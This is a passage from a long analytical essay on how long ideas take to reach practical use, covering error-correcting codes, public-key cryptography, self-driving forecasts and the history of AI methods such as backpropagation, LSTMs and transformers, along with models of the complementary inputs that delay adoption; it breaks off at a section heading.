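All three lags are longer than any rule in the table would give. A forecaster applying the thirty-year rule in 1962 would have expected wide use in 1992, when hardly anyone was working on the codes. But the television standard came only about seven years after the codes were rediscovered.

The same body chose polar codes, which Erdal Arıkan had published in 2009, for 5G's control channels. The two ideas came from the same branch of mathematics and entered the same standard in the same year, but their lags were 54 years and seven years. An estimate based on their average would have been wrong by more than 20 years for each.

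### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography came into use much sooner. Before it, two people who wanted to communicate secretly had to share a key in advance, which is impractical for a shop with a million customers it has never met. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent.

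Their method relies on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. Both people use the same public numbers, such as a prime p = 23 and a base g = 5. One secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder when 5⁴ is divided by 23, which is 4. The other secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder for 5³, which is 10. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power:

10⁴ mod 23 = 18 and 4³ mod 23 = 18

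Both now have 18, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper would have to work out a secret exponent from the public numbers. That is easy with a prime of 23, but no one knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the prime has hundreds of digits.

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a related system, RSA, in 1978. Lotus Notes, an office program released in 1989, was one of the first widely sold products to use it. In 1995 Netscape released SSL, a protocol that used public-key methods to protect credit card numbers sent to websites. Lotus Notes came 13 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, which fits the board's rule. Secure web shopping came 19 years after the paper, which fits Buxton's.

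The lag is longer if it is measured to the point where online sales make up a large share of shopping. According to the National Academies, they were still only 4.6 per cent of American retail sales in late 2011, 35 years after the paper. That figure reflects the pace of change in shopping more than the adoption of cryptography, which by then protected banking and much other traffic.

The choice of start event is even more flexible. The National Research Council's board calls number theory "a striking example" of research with unexpected benefits, because it had been pure mathematics without applications for hundreds of years. RSA depends on a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763. The lag from Euler's theorem to web commerce would be 232 years, but for almost all of that time there were no electronic computers and no one had proposed using the theorem for encryption. No one in 1763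 could have predicted anything useful from it. For a forecast, 1976 is a much better start, because "New Directions in Cryptography," published that year, identified both the problem and a way to solve it.

British government cryptographers had worked out the same ideas by the early 1970s, but their employer kept the work secret until 1997, so it had no effect on the commercial products. Measuring the lag from their work would add only a few years.

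### Testing the self-driving forecast

Lee predicted in a Washington Post article that self-driving cars would be commercially available in the 2020s and widely adopted in the 2030s. *Thirty years from prototype to product…the mouse* (Drobnis, 2013) summarised the article on 3 July 2013. Thirty years from Lee's start date of 2005 is 2035, but his prediction can already be checked in part.

The commercial cars arrived on time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Its licensed fleet in San Francisco is still a tiny share of the city's cars, but Lee had not predicted wide adoption by now.

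By late 2026, 21 years after Lee's start date for self-driving cars, they had real customers but no mass market. The mouse and the internet were at a broadly similar stage at that age. The mouse reached the Macintosh 21 years after Engelbart's first design, and the internet had its first commercial backbone 21 years after the ARPANET began. This mildly supports the rule, although Lee had chosen the mouse and the internet because they took about thirty years.

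The successful half of the forecast is weak evidence that thirty years is the right number. Counting from the same start date, the National Research Council's rule gives first products between 2015 and 2020, and Redwine and Riddle's mean gives a technology ready to spread in 2022. A driverless taxi service in 2020 is compatible with all of these. Lee also gave a ten-year window for commercial cars to arrive, which made the forecast more likely to be right.

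It also helped that he started from 2005, when vehicles first completed a long desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But Nextgov's *The Secret History of Self-Driving Cars* (2014) describes earlier self-driving vans from Munich and Carnegie Mellon University, and the rule fails if it starts from the Munich demonstration of 1987. Starting from Google's programme, which *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* dates to 2009, would move the predicted date of wide adoption to 2039.

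The second half will be a stricter test, but Lee did not say what share of cars or journeys would count as wide adoption. Driverless taxis could quite easily meet the diagram's standard of $1 billion in annual revenue, which at an assumed $20 a ride is 50 million rides a year, or about one for every seven Americans. To reach Redwine and Riddle's first milestone for popularization by 2035, they would need 40 per cent of potential users to adopt them. That would require much faster growth than a fleet of a few thousand cars in one city represents.

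## How long ideas in AI took

Some of the ideas that self-driving cars use to recognise pedestrians took more than forty years to come into wide use. Several newer ideas in AI, including the design behind today's chatbots, reached mass products in seven years or less. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether AI ideas now reach practical use faster, and the answer depends heavily on which ideas and dates they compare.

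### The artificial neuron

An artificial neuron adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough. McCulloch and Pitts (1943) proposed it as a simplified model of a nerve cell in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. In their version, every input is either on or off, and the neuron fires when the number of excitatory inputs that are on reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is on. With two excitatory inputs, a threshold of 2 makes the neuron compute "and", and a threshold of 1 makes it compute "or". As an example, they designed a network that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment.

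These networks could not learn, because McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a network's structure never changes. Fifteen years later, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron gave the first convincing demonstration of learning by adjusting the strength of its connections after each mistake. It had only one layer of adjustable connections, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such a network cannot compute some simple functions.

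Vardi's *The Long Game of Research* describes two cycles of hype and disappointment. Funding for AI declined after the 1969 book *Perceptrons* and recovered in the early 1980s, and a second slump lasted well into the 1990s. In 1958, and again in 1987, when researchers launched the annual Neural Information Processing Systems conference (now NeurIPS), a forecaster could reasonably have expected success within a few years.

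### Backpropagation

Networks with several layers can compute what the perceptron could not, but they are harder to train. The training examples give the right answer for the final layer and say nothing about what the middle layers should do. Backpropagation solves this by measuring the error E at the output and working backwards with the chain rule of calculus to find how much each connection weight w contributed to it. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

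new w = w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is the step size. The backward calculation takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, according to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), so it is practical even for networks with many weights.

Seppo Linnainmaa described backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis, which did not mention neural networks. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) credits Paul Werbos with first suggesting it for neural networks in 1974, though he did not publish the suggestion until 1981. The convincing result came in 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that units in a network's middle layers came to represent important features of a task without anyone specifying those features.

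Many researchers then lost interest. According to a recollection quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), they did so because support vector machines, a rival method, did better at recognising handwritten digits, which had been a classic success for backpropagation. Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) adds that by the late 1980s researchers had found networks with many layers hard to train in practice.

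### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same small filter, such as one that detects edges, at every position in an image. It then combines neighbouring results, so that shifting an object slightly changes the output little. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a computer simulation of a forerunner and reported that its response did not depend on a pattern's position. Researchers first trained convolutional networks with backpropagation in 1989.

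Banks were using the idea long before it became famous. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, 1997) described a cheque reader already in commercial use. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reported that the system read several million cheques per day. The idea therefore reached commercial use at most 17 years after Fukushima's paper and 8 years after the first training with backpropagation.

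Most accounts date the breakthrough later, to 2012, when a deep convolutional network called AlexNet won an image-labelling contest by a wide margin. The contest used photographs from ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled images. AlexNet's win came 32 years after Fukushima's paper. Which date to use depends on whether the question is when the idea began to do useful work or when it took over computer vision.

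### Game-tree search

In a 1950 paper, Claude Shannon described how a computer could choose a chess move by looking ahead. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on to a fixed depth, then scores each final position on features such as the pieces remaining. It works back from these scores to the current position, assuming that it will always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest.

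Shannon calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side meant scoring about a billion positions. At a millionth of a second each, which he considered very optimistic, one move would take more than 16 minutes. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed about five seconds to score a billion.

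Deep Blue came 47 years after Shannon's paper, but useful results came much earlier. The program Mac Hack beat a human in a tournament game in 1967, and shops were selling chess computers by the late 1970s.

Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicting in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until Deep Blue's victory in 1997. Some early researchers also believed that a program able to play great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue didn't, so even a forecaster who had predicted the right year could have been badly wrong about the consequences.

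### Long short-term memory

Some networks read a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time. They are hard to train because the error signal has to pass back through every step and tends to shrink on the way. If it loses 10 per cent at each step, about 0.5 per cent is left after 50 steps, and the network learns almost nothing from the start of the sequence.

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, avoids this with a memory cell that can carry a value forward almost unchanged. In the version now standard, the cell's value c at each step is

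c(t) = f · c(t − 1) + i · g

where g is new information, and f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. With f near 1 and i near 0, the cell keeps what it has.

*Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) dates LSTMs to a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber's survey, which he says must be biased by his familiarity with his own group's work, dates them to 1995. Recurrent networks won their first official competitions in 2009, and Google adopted LSTMs for voice search in 2015 and for its translation service in 2016. Counting from the 1997 paper, LSTMs took just under 20 years to reach wide use. The transformer appeared the year after Google Translate adopted LSTMs and soon replaced them in most language work.

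### The lag of deep learning

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, so its history includes several of these ideas. Its lag could start with the artificial neuron, the backpropagation algorithm, or the 1986 paper that popularised it. It could end with cheque reading, AlexNet or the release of ChatGPT.

| Start event | Cheque reader (1997) | AlexNet (2012) | ChatGPT (2022) |
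|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron (1943) | 54 years | 69 years | 79 years |
| Backpropagation (1970) | 27 years | 42 years | 52 years |
| Demonstration in neural networks (1986) | 11 years | 26 years | 36 years |

The choice of start event affects this lag more than the choice of end event, whereas for the mouse the end event mattered more. Moving the start from 1943 to 1986 shortens the lag by 43 years, while moving the end from the cheque reader to ChatGPT lengthens it by 25.

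The 1986 start is the most useful for forecasting, because by then researchers had a network, a way to train it and a demonstration that it worked. In 1943 they had no way to train a network. But choosing 1986 requires hindsight. At the time, many companies were investing in expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists, and a forecaster might well have measured the lag for those instead.

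ChatGPT is also a questionable end event for an idea from 1986, because it depended on a network design and a training method that both date from 2017. The 36-year lag includes the time it took to invent them.

### Four recent ideas

The transformer is a network that processes all the words in a passage together. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is, and uses those relevances to weight an average of information from the whole passage. It can do most of its calculations in parallel during training, whereas an LSTM has to work through the words in order. Its inventors, mostly at Google, published it in 2017 with record results in translation. By late 2019 Google was using a transformer called BERT to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. The transformer therefore took about two years to reach a mass product, or five if the product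 is ChatGPT.

Learning from human preferences trains a system on people's judgements, which helps when nobody can write down exactly what counts as good behaviour. People compare two outputs, A and B, and a model learns scores r that predict which one they will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If output A scores one point more than output B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The system then learns to produce outputs with high scores. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT, which it released five years later.

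Diffusion models generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time. They learn to do this by training on pictures with random noise added. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea in 2015, but the models' images became competitive with those of rival methods only in 2020. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion brought the technique to the public in 2022.

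The fourth idea is to have a language model write out its reasoning before it answers. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave a large model eight example problems with the steps written out, and its score on a test of school mathematics rose from about 18 to 57 per cent. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, to paying ChatGPT users in September 2024.

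| Idea | Published | First convincing result | First mass product | Lag from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Translation, 2017 | Google Search, 2019 | 2 years |
| Human preferences | 2017 | Summarising text, 2020 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | Realistic images, 2020 | Image generators, 2022 | 7 years |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2022 | Mathematics problems, 2022 | o1, 2024 | Nearly 3 years |

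These start dates are as debatable as the older ones. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula for predicting preferences in a 1952 statistics paper. If we count from that paper, learning from human preferences took 70 years to have practical impact.

### The case that lags have shortened

All four recent ideas reached a mass product within ten years of publication, while none of the five older ones did. The final stage, from a convincing result to a mass product, also looks shorter. It took eleven years for backpropagation, from the 1986 demonstration to the cheque reader, and six for recurrent networks, from their first competition wins to Google's use of LSTMs in voice search. For the four recent ideas, it took two or three years.

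One plausible reason for this is that Google and OpenAI employ researchers and also run widely used services, so they can add a new method to a product people already have. Another is that researchers share preprints and code online, so other groups can start building on a result almost immediately.

In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly AI researchers take up one another's work, using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Among papers that received at least 25 citations, the average time to reach 25 fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. The fall was steepest in the 2010s, and they attribute it largely to preprints and shared code.

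Part of this fall probably has other causes. The number of AI papers grew rapidly, so 25 citations became easier to collect. Right truncation also shortens the average for the newest papers, and Li and colleagues don't mention it among their limitations. Truncation affects the papers of the 2010s less, because they had at least five years to be cited. The citation data are also imprecise. The study gives the transformer paper 21,210 citations in one place and 6,466 in another, both from the same database.

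In *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026) collected 72,070 proposals for future research from papers on language processing published between 1979 and 2025. They searched for later papers that might have carried out the proposals and had a language model judge each match. They found that later papers had at least partly taken up about half of the proposals. Two human annotators checked a sample, and the stricter one rejected enough matches to lower that estimate to about 37 per cent.

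Among proposals that researchers took up, the median lag was 2 years and the mean was 4.85. The mean is higher because 18.3 per cent took more than ten years, and the published distribution implies that these took about 18 years on average. Only about 3 per cent took between six and ten years, which is strange if interest in old proposals fades gradually. Boriceanu and colleagues warn that wrong publication dates may explain some of the extreme lags. Their search may also have matched some old proposals with recent papers on similar topics and missed earlier papers that had already done the proposed work.

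The short median combines proposals from more than four decades, so it does not show that research has sped up. Both studies also measure how ideas spread within research. A proposal can lead to another paper in two years, and a paper can collect 25 citations in 700 days, without either having any practical use.

### The case that slow ideas are not yet visible

Right truncation also affects the list of recent ideas, because other ideas from the same years may yet have a practical impact after a long delay, as backpropagation did. Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues presented in 2017, represent an object's parts and how they fit together. They performed very well on handwritten digits, but no widely used product is known to depend on them. If one first does in 2050, their lag will be 33 years, longer than the lag from convolutional networks to AlexNet.

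A list of older ideas chosen today has the opposite fault, since it favours ideas that still matter and can omit ones that spread quickly and then faded, such as expert systems. According to a standard textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, an expert system called R1 helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Researchers began building expert systems in the mid-1960s, so the lag to substantial commercial use was about 20 years, less than half the time from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue.

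The comparison also times older ideas from their origins and newer ones from their last major improvement, which could explain much of the apparent acceleration. The transformer's lag starts in 2017, even though the transformer was a new arrangement of existing parts, including backpropagation and an earlier method for weighting words. AlexNet also combined existing parts. If its lag starts in 2012, it is less than a year, because Google launched a photo search based on the same kind of network in May 2013.

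The wait between a convincing result and a product has probably shortened, at least for ideas that a large company can add to an existing service. The evidence that ideas in general now take less time is much weaker. A fairer test would follow every paper from one year, successful or not. Capsule networks, the transformer and learning from human preferences all appeared at NeurIPS 2017, along with more than 600 other papers. At the end of 2027, someone could calculate what share of them reached a mass product within ten years and compare it with the share for papers from the first conference in 1987.

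## Why ideas wait: the other inputs they need

The transformer reached Google Search within two years partly because fast chips and huge collections of text already existed when its inventors published it. Backpropagation had neither in 1970. Such complementary inputs, the other things an idea needs before it works in practice, can also include components, materials and paying customers. Firms may also have to reorganise before a product is worth much to them.

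### The last-input model

Suppose that an idea can have no practical impact until every input it needs exists, and that people then need some time to develop it. If t1 is the year the idea appeared, t2 to tk are the years its complementary inputs arrived, and d is the development time in years, then

year of impact = max(t1, t2, …, tk) + d

where "max" means the latest of the dates. The lag from publication is the year of impact minus t1.

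In image recognition, for example, researchers first trained convolutional networks with backpropagation in 1989. Nvidia released software for running general calculations on its graphics chips in 2007, ImageNet appeared in 2009, and AlexNet combined all three in 2012. The last input arrived in 2009, so d is 3 years, while the lag, counted from 1989, is 23 years. If researchers had first trained these networks in 1999, the model would still put AlexNet in 2012, but the lag would be 13 years.

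In this model, a lag is long mostly because the idea came long before the last input it needed, so a long lag is poor evidence that the idea was hard to develop. The two codes in the 5G standard fit this quite well. Both had to wait until the industry wanted a new mobile standard, so their lags of 54 and 7 years differ only because the codes were published at different times. The fit is imperfect because satellite television could already have used Gallager's codes 13 years earlier.

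If the model is right, the average of past lags is a bad guide to a new idea's lag unless the new idea is about as far ahead of its inputs as the old ones were. A forecaster would do better to list the missing inputs, estimate when the last of them will arrive, and add d.

### Wissner-Gross's six breakthroughs

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross dated the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six well-known AI successes.

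| Breakthrough | Algorithm | Algorithm lag | Dataset | Dataset lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 years | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 years |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 years | Text from Google Web and News | 0 years |
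| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 years | Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet image labelling, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 years | ImageNet | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 years |

The mean lag is 18.2 years for the algorithms and 2.7 years for the datasets. Wissner-Gross inferred that a lack of suitable datasets may have held these breakthroughs back, and that building good ones might speed up progress roughly tenfold.

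In all six cases in the table, the dataset arrived after the algorithm. But whichever input arrives last must have the shortest lag, because its lag is just d. To show that data came last, Wissner-Gross would have to date everything else the systems needed, and he left out computing power. Deep Blue's collection of games was six years old in 1997, whereas IBM had designed new chips for that year's match, so by his own reasoning chips held Deep Blue back more than data did.

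He also dated each algorithm from its first publication, even when the system used a much later variant, but dated some datasets from their latest version. Watson's documents get a lag of one year because IBM updated them in 2010. Dating them from Wikipedia's launch in 2001 would make the lag ten years. Dating algorithms by their latest version would cut GoogLeNet's lag from 25 years to zero, because its particular design was new in 2014. The Atari games were decades old, but the software that let researchers train programs on them was new.

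We would also expect short dataset lags if data were easy to get, because a team ready to build a translation system will collect text for it. Google gathered its text in the same year as its result, which could have happened after a long wait for enough text to appear online or with no wait at all.

Selection on success affects the table too, since Wissner-Gross looked only at breakthroughs and left out any datasets that led nowhere.

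He suggested that, given the right training data, the algorithms and hardware of the time might already be enough for machines to write long compositions, complete standardised exams or pass the Turing test within a few years. We can now partly check that prediction. Language models were doing well on professional exams by 2023, but they were transformers, a design first published after he wrote, and their developers used far more computing power than anyone had in 2015, so data was not the only missing input.

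### The case for computing power

MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) argues instead that hardware efficiency was the main constraint on AI for 70 years. Shannon showed in 1948 how to predict the next piece of an English text from the words before it, and Rosenblatt was discussing networks with many layers by 1962. Neither had a computer that could do much with these ideas.

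To show how far off they were, the researchers estimated the cost of training a model like Anthropic's Claude Opus on hardware from three different years, assuming that training takes about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

| Year | Hardware | Cost in present-day dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC, an early electronic computer | $9 billion trillion |
| 2012 | Titan, then the largest supercomputer | $12 billion |
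| 2026 | Rented Nvidia H100 chips | $105 million |

The 1946 cost is about 70 million times the world's annual output, so no sponsor could have made up for the limits of the hardware. In 2012 a government or a very large company could have afforded the cost, but the researchers who built AlexNet could not.

Part of the accompanying argument depends on an arithmetic error. MIT FutureTech says the cost fell 719 trillion-fold between 1946 and 2012, but the costs in the table imply a fall of about 750 billion-fold. The article therefore concludes that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment over those years, when the correct figure is less than twice as much. The error doesn't affect the cost estimates themselves, which are enough to rule out a Claude Opus in Shannon's lifetime.

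There is no single date when enough computing power became available. Its estimated cost fell by about a third each year on average between 1946 and 2012. At that rate, the same training run would have cost around $1 trillion in 2001. Whether the hardware was available by then depends on what someone was willing to pay, which depends on how promising the idea looked. The date also depends on the task, since banks were reading cheques with neural networks in the 1990s.

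MIT FutureTech treats data and algorithms as largely dependent on computing. The internet, which supplied most of the text, required cheap computers in millions of homes. With faster machines, researchers might also have seen earlier which algorithms were worth pursuing. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to give computing, data and algorithms the separate dates that the last-input model requires.

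Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024), in *How Small is Big Enough?*, give data a larger role. They argue that open collections of labelled examples became decisive for deep learning once graphics chips had eased the shortage of computing power. They focus on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories that graduate students labelled mostly at a summer school in 2008. Researchers could train a network on it using a personal computer, then test the most successful designs on harder collections such as ImageNet.

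A study of 28,393 machine-learning papers from 2010 to 2022 found that those using the CIFAR-10 dataset had more citations in patents and a strong early influence on other research. This doesn't prove that the dataset caused their influence, because researchers with promising ideas may have chosen the benchmark everyone else was using. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, after which the dataset is named, helped fund the study.

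The model also can't represent one input partly replacing another, because it takes the latest of several fixed dates. CIFAR-10, for example, partly replaced computing power, because its small images reduced the amount that experiments required. *Timing Technology*, an essay on why good forecasts so often get the date wrong, makes the same point more generally: enough progress in one area, particularly computing power, can sometimes make up for too little in another.

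People in a field may also misjudge which input is missing. *Timing Technology* quotes the AI researcher Donald Michie, who wrote in 1970 that his colleagues mostly agreed that hardware was not the chief obstacle to human-level AI. The essay estimates that they had at most a millionth of the computing resources they needed. A forecaster who used the last-input model in 1970 and relied on expert opinion would therefore have watched for the wrong input. By 1990, according to a review that MIT FutureTech quotes, neural-network researchers knew that slow computers were keeping their networks small.

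### The hardware lottery

Hardware may also determine which ideas succeed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She compares this to the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way, since any one deficiency can make an idea fail.

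Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s, but manufacturers could not make its parts precisely enough, and working general-purpose computers became possible only with the electronics of the 1940s. Neural networks also lacked suitable hardware in the 1980s and 1990s, when processors mostly did one calculation at a time. Graphics chips, developed for video games, do many at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, a team at Stanford and Nvidia trained a network of similar size on three computers with graphics chips.

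Under the last-input model, the missing input eventually turns up. Hooker is more pessimistic, because manufacturers now design chips for the kinds of AI that already make money, which makes it more expensive to try anything else. She gives the example of capsule networks, which run poorly on current chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which generates language by gradually refining a whole passage and has had much less hardware support than transformers. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, describes any idea that doesn't consist mainly of multiplying large matrices as a high-risk long shot, so such an idea might never have practical impact.

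Researchers have some influence over when new hardware arrives. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper about how language researchers should respond to very large models, recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available. That would give manufacturers a reason to build it. Forecasters therefore can't treat the arrival date as fixed, because it depends partly on the idea.

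It is hard to know how many good ideas have lost the hardware lottery. The persuasive examples are ideas such as neural networks, which succeeded only once suitable hardware was available. Capsule networks may need different chips, or they may not be very useful on any chip. Hooker recognises that nobody can observe what would have happened with different hardware, and building chips to test every neglected idea would be extremely expensive.

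### Development time

So far d, the number left after subtracting dates, has been small. If d is often large, a long lag is only weak evidence of when the last input arrived.

In *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, published on The Roots of Progress, Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of technology, proposes a way to decide when a wait needs explaining. Crawford starts counting the wait only once the invention is technically possible and has a market at a price someone will pay. Technical possibility can depend on scientific knowledge, components, materials and manufacturing techniques. A prototype isn't enough to meet these conditions. For example, early light bulbs that burned out too quickly were of little practical use.

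After that, someone still has to think of the invention, find the time and money, and get through the failures. Crawford expects this to go faster when there is more research, better communication between researchers, a larger market and less social disapproval. He would not be surprised by a wait of many years for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, or centuries for an earlier one. He considers it normal that more than fifty years passed between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's, and more than ten between the discovery of penicillin and its development into a drug.

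Some of the fifty years counted as development may have been a wait for an input, since Watt needed accurately bored cylinders and the ironmaster John Wilkinson could supply them only from the mid-1770s. Crawford came to a similar view of naval signal flags. He had been puzzled that navies took until the late 1700s to adopt flag-based messaging, but then he read that ships needed telescopes to make out the flags.

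One of his readers objected that the theory isn't really falsifiable, because social and cultural restrictions can explain any delay. The last-input model has the same weakness, because anyone who looks hard enough at the years before a success will find something new that seems essential. The model is testable only if someone lists the necessary inputs before knowing when the idea succeeded.

Insiders have tried to work out how much of virtual reality's delay was a wait for components and how much was neglect. Researchers foresaw the technology in the 1950s. In interviews quoted in *Timing Technology*, the pioneer Jaron Lanier blames the long delay on the cost of components, including sensors, displays and batteries. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says that someone could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention. Facebook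 agreed to buy Oculus in 2014, and Luckey has an interest in saying that only he noticed the opportunity. If both men are right, the wait for components lasted about fifty years and the neglect only a few.

### Potter's 190 inventions

In 2026, Brian Potter, who writes about technology and construction, tried to estimate development times on a much larger scale by asking the language model Claude Opus 4.7 how much earlier each of 190 inventions could have appeared. He got 166 usable answers. For the aeroplane, the critical input was an engine powerful enough for its weight. Such engines existed by about 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for powered flight. The Wright brothers flew about 15 years later, in 1903.

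In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, the economist Alex Tabarrok reports that most of the inventions could not have come much earlier. Few came more than a century after they became possible, and the gaps were generally short for those made after 1900. Tabarrok finds this reassuring, since it suggests that people usually invent useful things soon after they can. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete were among those that came very late. Canning and the Jacquard loom, which used punched cards to weave patterns, also came late.

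If the answers are accurate, they support the last-input model, because they imply that d is usually short compared with the decades or centuries that ideas often wait. But a language model's judgement about what could have happened is weak evidence. The model learned about these inventions from histories written afterwards, which describe the parts the inventor used. It may therefore list those parts as necessary when something older would have worked, which would make the gap too short. Its training data also includes the dates of the inventions, which may bias its answers towards those dates. No one can check the answers against the truth, but Potter published his prompt and the full output, so historians can check the reasoning for inventions they know well.

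The short gaps after 1900 could be real, since far more people now do research. They could also come from right truncation, because Potter's list can't include a simple device that someone could have built in 1950 but nobody has thought of yet.

### Can researchers avoid delay?

A purely theoretical idea may need only earlier ideas, so a long wait for one is harder to blame on hardware or materials. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of a research institute, argued that theoretical discovery is rather inefficient and often suffers large, unnecessary delays. Philosophers didn't begin serious work on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right until 1989, though he thought they had the necessary tools in Jeremy Bentham's time, around 1800. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1959 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an explosion of improvement, but by Muehlhauser's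 account no professional philosopher analysed the claim until 2010. He attributed such delays to theorists getting little personal reward for this work and to young researchers choosing topics that will quickly earn them a permanent job.

Some researchers disagreed. One replied that others had already explored almost every promising idea he had come up with, and that he made progress mainly when a problem needed a rare combination of tools. Others thought that good ideas were hard to find because there are so many possible ones, and that an idea can look obvious a generation later even if it was hard to find at the time. They also suspected that Muehlhauser had chosen his examples with hindsight, since several topics had not seemed important until recently.

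One critic challenged Muehlhauser to name an easy discovery that nobody had yet made. This is a much better test than a list of late discoveries, which can't show how common such delays are. Muehlhauser accepted that it is often hard to tell what caused a particular delay.

Markov chain Monte Carlo supports his side better than any of his own examples. It estimates averages over a complicated probability distribution by taking a long random walk that spends more time at the more probable values. Physicists invented it in the early 1950s, but Bayesian statisticians, who constantly need such averages, did not take it up until around 1990. Computers were scarce at first, which explains some of the delay. But a leading statistics journal published a more general version in 1970, and it still did not catch on for Bayesian work. It is hard to name an input that was missing for the next twenty years,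 other than people who knew both the physicists' method and the statisticians' problem.

A faster variant, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, was adopted after a similar delay. Physicists published it in 1987, and by the mid-1990s researchers had shown that it could be hundreds of times faster for some Bayesian neural networks. Most statisticians ignored it until after a review article appeared in 2010. By then the idea, a convincing demonstration and adequate computers had all existed for about 15 years.

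Low-density parity-check codes may have suffered from some of the same neglect. Textbooks kept saying for decades that practical codes were unlikely to come close to the theoretical limit. Anyone who believed that had little reason to go back to Gallager's paper when computers improved. Under the last-input model, researchers should return to an idea as soon as it becomes feasible, but they can't do that if they have forgotten it or been taught that it won't work.

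Such neglect makes d longer and less predictable. It also means d could fall if researchers get better at searching old literature, even if every other input arrives at the same pace.

### Practice before theory

Sometimes the theory comes after the technology. Smiths made steel for more than two thousand years before French chemists showed in 1786 that carbon distinguished it from iron. Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theoretical limit on an engine's efficiency. Guglielmo Marconi sent a radio signal across the Atlantic in 1901, before anyone knew that a layer of the upper atmosphere bends such signals back towards the ground. *Timing Technology* uses his success to argue that a project can work even when the best available theory suggests it will fail.

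Deep learning is partly like this. Its builders used some old mathematics, including the chain rule, but they still have no good theory of why very large networks work so well. The decade after AlexNet would have surprised an expert who expected AI progress to depend on such a theory. Chess was different, since it is hard to see how anyone could have written a strong program without first having the idea of searching a tree of moves.

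A dataset of lags that starts from published theories leaves out technologies that worked before anyone could explain them. Their lags would be negative. So the lack of a theory is a reason to expect a wait only if the technology can't be built by trial and error.

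## From working product to economic effect

The last-input model covers the time until an idea first has practical impact, when a product may have only a few thousand customers. Most potential users still have to adopt it, and many have to change how they work before economists can find any effect on output. For the car and the flat-screen television, adoption took at least twice as long as getting from invention to a first product.

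### Time to widespread use

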